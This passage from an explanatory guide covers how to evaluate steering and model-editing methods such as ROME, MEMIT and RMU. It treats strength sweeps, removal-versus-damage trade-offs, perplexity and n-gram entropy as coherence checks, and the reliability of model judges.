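Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 12 concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. On a million tokens of web text, the loss was consistently lowest at or near α = 0 and rose on both sides. The probability that a model's output expressed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions, particularly after steering in early layers. Some exceptions arose because the language model used to judge the outputs had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as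 expressing evil, and a stricter prompt removed much of the problem. When they steered models towards evil, MMLU accuracy also fell as α increased.

At very high strengths, the loss stopped rising, but the model had not recovered. Real models rescale their internal vectors before producing an answer, so a large enough push outweighs everything else, and the output depends only on the steering direction, not the prompt. A flat stretch in a loss curve can therefore mean that the edit is harmless, if the loss is low, or that the model has completely broken down, if the loss is high.

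These experiments steered models towards character traits and topics, so the curves for a single fact could look different. The proof that steering always does harm also assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly. A real model contains errors, and an edit could in principle correct some of them.

### Why pushing past zero can create a new wrong answer

Suppose a model gives only three possible answers to the Eiffel Tower prompt, and *M* is 2 for "Paris", 0 for "Lyon" and −1 for "Bangkok". The formula then gives these probabilities as the edit becomes more negative:

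| α | Paris | Lyon | Bangkok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| −1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| −2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| −3 | <1% | 31% | 69% |
| −5 | <1% | 6% | 94% |

Probabilities add up to 100%, so any probability "Paris" loses goes to the other answers. At first, most of it goes to "Lyon", which was already the second most likely. But subtracting the direction also favours the answers least associated with Paris. Beyond about α = −2.2, the most likely answer becomes "Bangkok", which had a probability of only 1% in the original model. By then, the edit is adding evidence for Bangkok rather than just removing evidence for Paris.

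No strength in this table makes the model uncertain in the way a model without the fact would be. The probabilities are most evenly spread somewhere between −1 and −2, and at more negative strengths the model becomes confident again. To a tester who measures only the probability of "Paris", the edit would appear to improve steadily up to −5.

The answer to the bat question may have switched from A to C because C was already the runner-up or because the negative push favoured it. In the steering experiments, none of the most likely tokens that Taimeskhanov and colleagues examined at α = −200 was related to the suppressed concept. A negative direction doesn't have to correspond to a meaningful opposite, and some concepts, such as Paris, have no obvious opposite.

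A strong enough edit can also push the model away from the correct answers for neighbouring facts. In the two-dimensional example, a strength above 1.67 pushed it away from "Paris" for the Louvre.

### Choosing which strengths to test

A sweep of edit strengths should include zero, which ought to reproduce the unedited model exactly. If it doesn't, the editing software is changing something else. This can happen with sparse autoencoders because they reconstruct the model's activations imperfectly, so replacing the activations with the reconstruction does some damage before any feature is changed.

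The test should also include both adding and subtracting the direction. If the direction represents the tower's location, adding it should make "Paris" more likely and subtracting it should make "Paris" less likely. If both make "Paris" less likely, the edit may only be disrupting the model. An increase is hard to detect when the unedited model already gives "Paris" a probability near 100%, so the tester should include prompts where the model is less certain. The text may also become incoherent at a different strength for each sign, so the two should be measured separately.

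The spacing of the values matters because the answer can change suddenly. In the bat question, almost all of the change occurred between −10 and −20. A sweep of 0, −50 and −100 would have produced only an unedited answer and two excessive edits. It is better to start with widely spaced values and then add more around the point where the target answer changes.

A strength setting that works in one layer can be too weak in another. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues studied RMU's strength setting, *c*, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. This setting is the length of RMU's random target vector. With *c* = 6.5, RMU worked in layers 3 to 10 of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B but not in layers 11 to 31, where the model's vectors were already longer than 6.5 and training barely changed their length. Expressing strength as a multiple of the vectors'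 usual length makes layers easier to compare.

Huu-Tien and colleagues built this into a variant called Adaptive RMU, which sets the target length to five times the original length. At layer 7, it reduced accuracy on hazardous biology from 63.7% to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for ordinary RMU. MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 55.0%, compared with 56.8% for ordinary RMU. They present Adaptive RMU as an improvement, and it does make RMU work in more layers. At layer 7, however, it may just be a stronger edit. They found that raising *c* in ordinary RMU also increases forgetting and lowers MMLU accuracy, so Adaptive RMU should be compared with ordinary RMU at a higher *c*. Reducing biology accuracy below 25% also had no value, because guessing gives 25%.

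### Reading the trade-off and choosing a setting

The most useful graph plots target removal against control damage, with one point for each edit strength. Because strength is not an axis, the graph can compare methods even though an α of 2 means different things in each. Near controls, distant controls and loss on ordinary text should each have their own curve.

Suppose two methods for removing the tower's location give these invented results:

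| Method and strength | Probability of "Paris" for the tower | Near controls lost |
|---|---|---|
| A, 0.5 | 40% | 2% |
| A, 1 | 10% | 8% |
| A, 2 | 1% | 30% |
| B, 1 | 30% | 6% |
| B, 2 | 10% | 15% |
| B, 3 | 4% | 22% |

When A and B both bring "Paris" down to 10%, A loses 8% of the near controls and B loses 15%. If their developers recommend strengths of 2 for A and 1 for B, comparing them at those strengths makes B look far more precise, with 6% lost instead of 30%, but B has also removed much less. If the tested strengths don't produce the same level of removal, the tester can run a few more between them.

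The purpose of the edit should determine the level at which the methods are matched. Matching them at 0% would favor methods that overshoot in the way that produced "Bangkok".

The tester should split the target prompts into two sets, as with the controls, and use one to pick the edit's strength and the other to report results. Each target prompt's result is also worth plotting, because an average probability of 45% for "Paris" could mean that the edit partly worked on every prompt or that it worked completely on half of them.

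Some researchers instead limit the control damage and compare how much each method removes within that limit. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, did this for methods that erase concepts such as gender from language models' internal representations. They allowed accuracy on a control concept to fall by at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 percentage points. Within each limit, they used each method's closest step to complete erasure. They measured the remaining information by training a new classifier to predict the concept and subtracting the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. Scores below that baseline also counted as errors, which discourages overshooting.

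Their method, MANCE++, keeps each small edit within the directions in which nearby natural representations vary. They compared it with a version that could move in any direction, with a similar average step size:

| Limit on control damage | MANCE++: information left | Settings within limit | Unconstrained: information left | Settings within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.6 | 33 of 39 | 5.7 | 20 of 39 |
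| 3 points | 0.0 | 37 of 39 | 9.8 | 30 of 39 |
| 10 points | 0.0 | 39 of 39 | 9.8 | 33 of 39 |

The unconstrained version's average worsens from 5.7 to 9.8 points under the looser limit because ten more settings, presumably harder ones, now meet the limit and enter the calculation. Loosening the limit can't make any single result worse, since the earlier step is still available. Avitan and colleagues therefore report how many settings each average covers. Comparing methods only on settings where both meet the limit would be better still.

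The comparison is good evidence that the size of an edit doesn't determine its damage, but weaker evidence about what causes the damage. MANCE++ also adjusts the step size for each example, while the unconstrained version uses one step size throughout, so the constraint isn't the only difference between them. The best steps also appear to have been chosen on the same test examples used for the reported scores, which would make all the iterative methods look somewhat better than they are.

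If one method's trade-off curve is better at every point, matching on removal and matching on damage give the same ranking. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the level of removal or damage at which the tester compares the methods. Matching on removal suits a deletion request, where the fact must be removed and the tester needs to know what else is lost. Matching on damage suits a company that wants to remove as much as it can while losing only a little general accuracy.

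## How can one judge whether the edited model is still coherent?

The scores on a trade-off curve mostly come from one-word answers, which a model can get right even if it can no longer write a paragraph. Scoring "The Louvre is located in the city of" takes one prediction, based on text that a person wrote. A 200-token description of the Louvre takes 200 predictions, and each one after the first depends on what the model has already written. Suppose an edit gives the model a 1% chance at each token of getting stuck in a loop. It would still answer 99% of one-token prompts normally, but only 13% of its 200-token replies would avoid the loop (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

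Control scores can miss a loss of coherence. Meng and colleagues concluded that the control score on zsRE isn't sensitive to a loss of fluency. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from two ROME edits, each to a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL. One edit changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, and the other moved the headquarters of Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto.

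| Measure | Motion edit | Vanderbilt edit |
|---|---|---|
| Control score (higher is better) | 1 | 0 |
| Similarity to reference texts (higher is better) | 69.1 | 43.7 |
| N-gram entropy (higher is less repetitive) | 612 | 643 |
| Perplexity on human text (lower is better) | 6,275 | 68 |
| PIQA, a two-option reasoning test | 54.6% | 70.8% |

The unedited model has a perplexity of 68 and also scores 70.8% on PIQA, where guessing gives 50%. The Vanderbilt edit therefore left the model's general ability intact, while the Motion edit destroyed it. The control score ranks the two edits in the wrong order, and its values of exactly 1 and 0 suggest that it used very few questions per edit. The broken model's text was also closer to the reference texts. Of the first four measures, only perplexity clearly identified the broken model.

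### Perplexity on human text

To measure perplexity, the tester gives the edited model a text of *T* tokens and calculates

exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₍<ₜ₎))

One can measure the edited model's perplexity on ordinary text, which requires no answer key or judge. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. Yang and colleagues collected 10,000 English sentences from books, Wikipedia and web pages for this test, and found that smaller samples worked almost as well.

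Yang and colleagues tested whether an edited model's perplexity predicts its abilities. They edited three models to produce 23 versions of each, with perplexities ranging from near the original value to about 50,000, and ran every version on standard benchmarks. Higher perplexity generally went with worse results on every benchmark. They recommend using perplexity to detect drastic damage, not to measure ability precisely.

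Narrow damage is harder to detect because perplexity, like the web-text loss in the clamping experiments, averages over every token. If an edit makes one token in a thousand a thousand times less likely, perplexity rises by only 0.7%. A model that becomes incoherent whenever it writes about Paris could therefore have nearly normal perplexity on general text.

The test also supplies the correct human-written words at every step, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. A model that would start repeating "Paris" after generating ten words may still predict the eleventh word of a human-written sentence well.

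### Perplexity of the model's own writing

Some papers use "perplexity" for a different test, in which the edited model writes a reply and the unedited model then calculates how likely that reply was. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, measure it this way. Papers should state both whose text they used and which model scored it:

| Text | Model that scores it | What a low value means |
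|---|---|---|
| Human writing | Edited | The edited model can still predict ordinary text |
| The edited model's replies | Unedited | The original model finds the replies likely |
| The edited model's replies | Edited | The edited model finds its own replies likely |

The version in the last row is a poor test because a broken model may assign a high probability to its own gibberish. The version in the middle row does test the writing, but a low value doesn't guarantee good text. After "Paris Paris Paris Paris", a language model tends to assign a high probability to another "Paris", so a long loop can score well. A successful removal can also score badly. If the original model strongly predicted the Eiffel Tower's location, it will assign a low probability to "I don't know which city the Eiffel Tower is in", however well written the sentence is.

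### N-gram entropy

Repetition is easy to measure directly. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and the entropy of a text's n-grams is

*H*ₙ = −Σ *f*(*g*) log₂ *f*(*g*)

where *f*(*g*) is the share of the text's n-grams that are *g*. Meng and colleagues' fluency score combines the values for pairs and triples of words. These are the values for three nine-word texts, ignoring capital letters:

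| Text | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| The tower has stood beside the river since 1889 | 3.00 | 2.81 |
| The tower is in Paris Paris Paris Paris Paris | 2.00 | 2.13 |
| Since the stood river 1889 beside has tower the | 3.00 | 2.81 |

The normal sentence has eight different pairs, each with a share of 1/8, so *H*₂ = log₂ 8 = 3. In the repetitive sentence, "Paris Paris" accounts for four of the eight pairs. Each of the other four contributes (1/8) × 3, and "Paris Paris" contributes (1/2) × 1, so *H*₂ = 2.

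The last text contains the same words as the first in a meaningless order but scores just as high. N-gram entropy detects loops but not nonsense, which is why the Motion edit scored less than 5% below the harmless one. The maximum possible score also rises with the length of the text, so the tester should compare replies of the same length. Otherwise a short, sensible answer can look more repetitive than a long, rambling one.

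### How a single edit can break a model

Yang and colleagues used ROME to teach GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. After this one edit, the model wrote meaningless text, and its scores on three benchmarks fell almost to the level of guessing.

The study used perplexity to search for more edits that damage the model, because running benchmarks after every possible edit would have taken too long. It applied edits from CounterFact separately to the original GPT-J and measured each edited model's perplexity on 50 sentences. Most edits had little effect, but a few led to extremely high perplexity. When the 30 models with the highest perplexity were run on the benchmarks, their performance had dropped sharply on all three tasks. Edits from zsRE produced no such cases.

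Researchers who counted any perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse found 85 cases in GPT-J, 77 in GPT-2 XL and 21 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. If they tried all 21,919 edits in CounterFact, about 0.4% of edits to each GPT model and 0.1% of edits to Llama 2 caused a collapse. The worst edit to GPT-J raised its perplexity from 50 to 184,391. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 61.4% to zero.

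The risk for some subjects is much higher than these averages. In the two GPT models, most subjects that caused a collapse were single common words at the start of the prompt, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft". Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 more edits of this kind, and 469 of them, about a third, made GPT-2 XL collapse. In Llama 2, the typical subject was a name that ended in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr." The Eiffel Tower fits neither pattern, but an edit to a fact about Paris could fit the first.

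A perplexity threshold of 1,000 also misses serious damage short of total collapse. After 107 ordinary MEMIT edits in a row, Llama 2's perplexity rose only from 37 to 100, but its score on Natural Questions, a test of factual question answering, dropped from 18.6% to 1.2%. A tester should therefore investigate any clear rise in perplexity over the unedited model.

To look for the cause of collapse, Yang and colleagues compared a Llama 2 edit that led to one with an edit that didn't, and found that the harmful edit had changed the weights far more. They left explaining why the changes were so large, and finding a fix, to later work.

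The collapse may come from ROME's formula, which divides the edit by (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*, so a value near zero produces an enormous change. If both copies of *k*\* are the same key, the value is always positive. It could come close to zero if the software used the key averaged over random openings in one place and the key for the subject alone in the other. The two keys could differ most when the subject starts the prompt and has no text before it, which would fit the cases in the GPT models. If this is the cause, using the same kind of key in both places should prevent the collapse. Whatever the cause, comparing the size of the weight change with that of ordinary edits is a quick check before using the edited model.

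### When benchmarks stay stable but the writing gets worse

Benchmarks such as MMLU can detect a total collapse. But like one-word controls, they usually require only one prediction per question, so a model can pass them even after its longer answers have deteriorated.

Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards or away from six personas, such as evil, sycophantic and humorous. They did this by adding or subtracting a persona's direction in the model's internal vectors at a range of strengths. GPT-4.1-mini rated the coherence of 200 replies per persona from 0 to 100, and they averaged the results over five runs.

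MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the replies were incoherent. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, dropped modestly, but only at strengths above those where coherence collapsed. The perplexity of the replies, scored by the unsteered model, was an inconsistent measure of coherence. It broadly followed the loss of coherence in Llama, but in Qwen it rose by similar amounts in both steering directions even though coherence did not fall equally in both.

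Coherence fell earlier and more steeply when Izawa and colleagues pushed the model towards an extreme persona than when they pushed it back towards neutral behaviour. They think this is because an extreme persona takes the model further from the kind of text it normally produces. Pushing too far in the neutral direction eventually damaged coherence as well.

These experiments changed the style of the replies and did not remove facts. The coherence rating also penalized hallucinations and confusion, so some of the decline may reflect false content instead of bad writing. If the explanation is right, though, the harm depends on what an edit pushes the model towards, not on whether the edit is positive or negative. Subtracting a direction for Paris might be fairly harmless while it only weakens "Paris", then become harmful once it starts pushing the model towards "Bangkok".

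The location of the edit mattered too. Izawa and colleagues compared adding the direction to the model's main internal vector with changing only three attention heads that seemed to control style. They measured how well each approach controlled the persona while coherence stayed at 80 or above. Changing the three heads gave the best results in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and nine of 12 for Llama. A drop in coherence at a given strength may therefore mean that the edit is in the wrong place, not that the concept can't be changed cleanly.

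Relevance needs a separate score, because a model can write good sentences that don't answer the question. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards 50 behaviours, and both coherence and relevance fell steadily as they increased the strength. Over all their trials, steered replies averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 79 to 82 when they asked for the behaviour in the prompt instead. The steered averages probably include strengths that no one would choose in practice, so they exaggerate the damage from a well-chosen edit.

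### Combining scores from a model judge

Reading thousands of replies is slow, so researchers often ask another language model to rate them. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, created a widely used version for steering. The judge gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the chosen concept (*c*), how well it addresses the instruction (*i*) and how fluent it is (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

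3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

The harmonic mean of the three scores is zero if any of them is zero. A reply that includes the concept and addresses the instruction perfectly but is gibberish scores (2, 2, 0), which gives an ordinary average of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0.

This property matters even more when the edit removes a fact. Gibberish about the Eiffel Tower doesn't place it in Paris, so it gets full marks for removal. To adapt the score, the tester would set *c* to 2 when the association is absent and 0 when it is clearly present. The harmonic mean would then give the gibberish a low score.

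A sweep in Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Steerable by Design*, shows how misleading a concept score can be by itself. They steered a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model towards 100 concepts, using the same kind of direction as Taimeskhanov and colleagues. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the replies on AxBench's scale. The last column is the harmonic mean of fluency and instruction-following only:

| Strength | Concept | Fluency and instruction |
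|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 1.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 1.11 | 0.03 |

Raising the strength from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82 but made most of the replies incoherent. At higher strengths, the text was no longer language, but the judge still gave it credit for words related to the concept. With the same method at a strength of 1, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 1.47 for fluency and instruction-following, so a strength that leaves one model coherent can make another incoherent. Like the persona study, this experiment added concepts rather than removing facts.

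Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, found a similar trade-off, with the combined score usually highest at a moderate steering strength. Narrow targets were much harder. When the goal was to make the model use a particular word or phrase, the steered replies often lacked it even at strengths that damaged the writing. Removing one association is also a narrow target, so stronger suppression could harm the text without removing the fact, though their experiments don't test this directly.

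A combined score also doesn't show why a result is low. Ratings of (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1) both give 1.5, but the first reply only partly achieves the goal and the second is badly written. The order of averaging matters too. Suppose half the replies lack the association but are gibberish, and the other half are fluent but still contain it. Removal and fluency each average 1, so the harmonic mean of the two averages is also 1, although no reply is acceptable. Calculating the harmonic mean for each reply first correctly gives 0.

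### How much depends on the judge?

Some researchers use a language model's judgments of coherence to set the edit strength. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used GPT-5 nano to find the highest strength at which steered replies were still coherent. It used a binary search, which repeatedly halved the range of possible strengths, moving up after a coherent result and down after an incoherent one. A more lenient judge would end the search at a higher strength, making the edit look more powerful.

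Castillo and colleagues' comparison with human readers gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Three people rated the fluency of 150 replies without knowing which method had produced them:

| Human rating | Judge gave 0 | Judge gave 1 | Judge gave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 43 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 73 | 15 |

If "coherent" means a rating of 2, 88 replies are coherent by the human readers' ratings and 15 by the judge's. A search using this judge would probably stop at a much lower strength than one using human readers. If a rating of 1 is enough, the totals are close, at 135 and 141, but the judge's total includes ten of the 15 replies that the human readers considered incoherent.

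Castillo and colleagues argue that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That's fair for the concept score, but for fluency the judge matched the human rating only 42.0% of the time, compared with 58.8% for pairs of people. Replies that the judge rated higher did get higher ratings from people on average. The judge is therefore more useful for comparing groups of replies than for deciding whether a particular reply is acceptable.

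Missing ratings can also hide failures. Bas and Novak left out cases in which their judge refused to answer or didn't give a clear enough numerical score. If gibberish is more likely to go unrated, the average will leave out some of the worst replies. A tester should count the unrated replies and read them.

### Testing with long answers

A better test asks for answers of at least 200 words to several kinds of prompt. For the Eiffel Tower edit, these could include:

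- **Target:** Write a guide to a day at the Eiffel Tower.
- **Control:** Describe the Louvre to someone who has never visited it.
- **Neutral:** Explain how to repair a bicycle tyre.

If the model breaks down only when it writes about the tower, the damage probably depends on the edited subject, as the experiments on attention drift would predict. If it also can't explain how to repair a tyre, the edit has damaged its writing in general. Each category needs many prompts, and the tester should generate replies from the edited and unedited models with the same settings.

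The raters, whether people or a model, should then compare the two replies to each prompt without knowing which model wrote which. They should judge fluency and relevance separately, since "I don't know" is fluent but useless as an answer to a question about bicycle tyres. Including some pairs in which both replies come from the unedited model helps show how often the raters see a difference when there was no edit. A model judge should see every pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever reply comes first. A person should still read a random sample of the replies and all the lowest-rated ones.

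The report should give the share of failed replies and print some of the worst, because an average can make rare failures almost invisible. If 291 of 300 replies get the top fluency rating of 2 and nine are gibberish rated 0, the average is still 1.94.

Averages can also hide a collapse when a method is tested on many separate edits. Yang and colleagues suspect that earlier studies overlooked the collapses because they used samples or averages. If 999 edited models have a perplexity of 50 and one has 184,391, the median is 50 and the mean is about 234. A reader couldn't tell from either number that one edit in a thousand destroyed the model.
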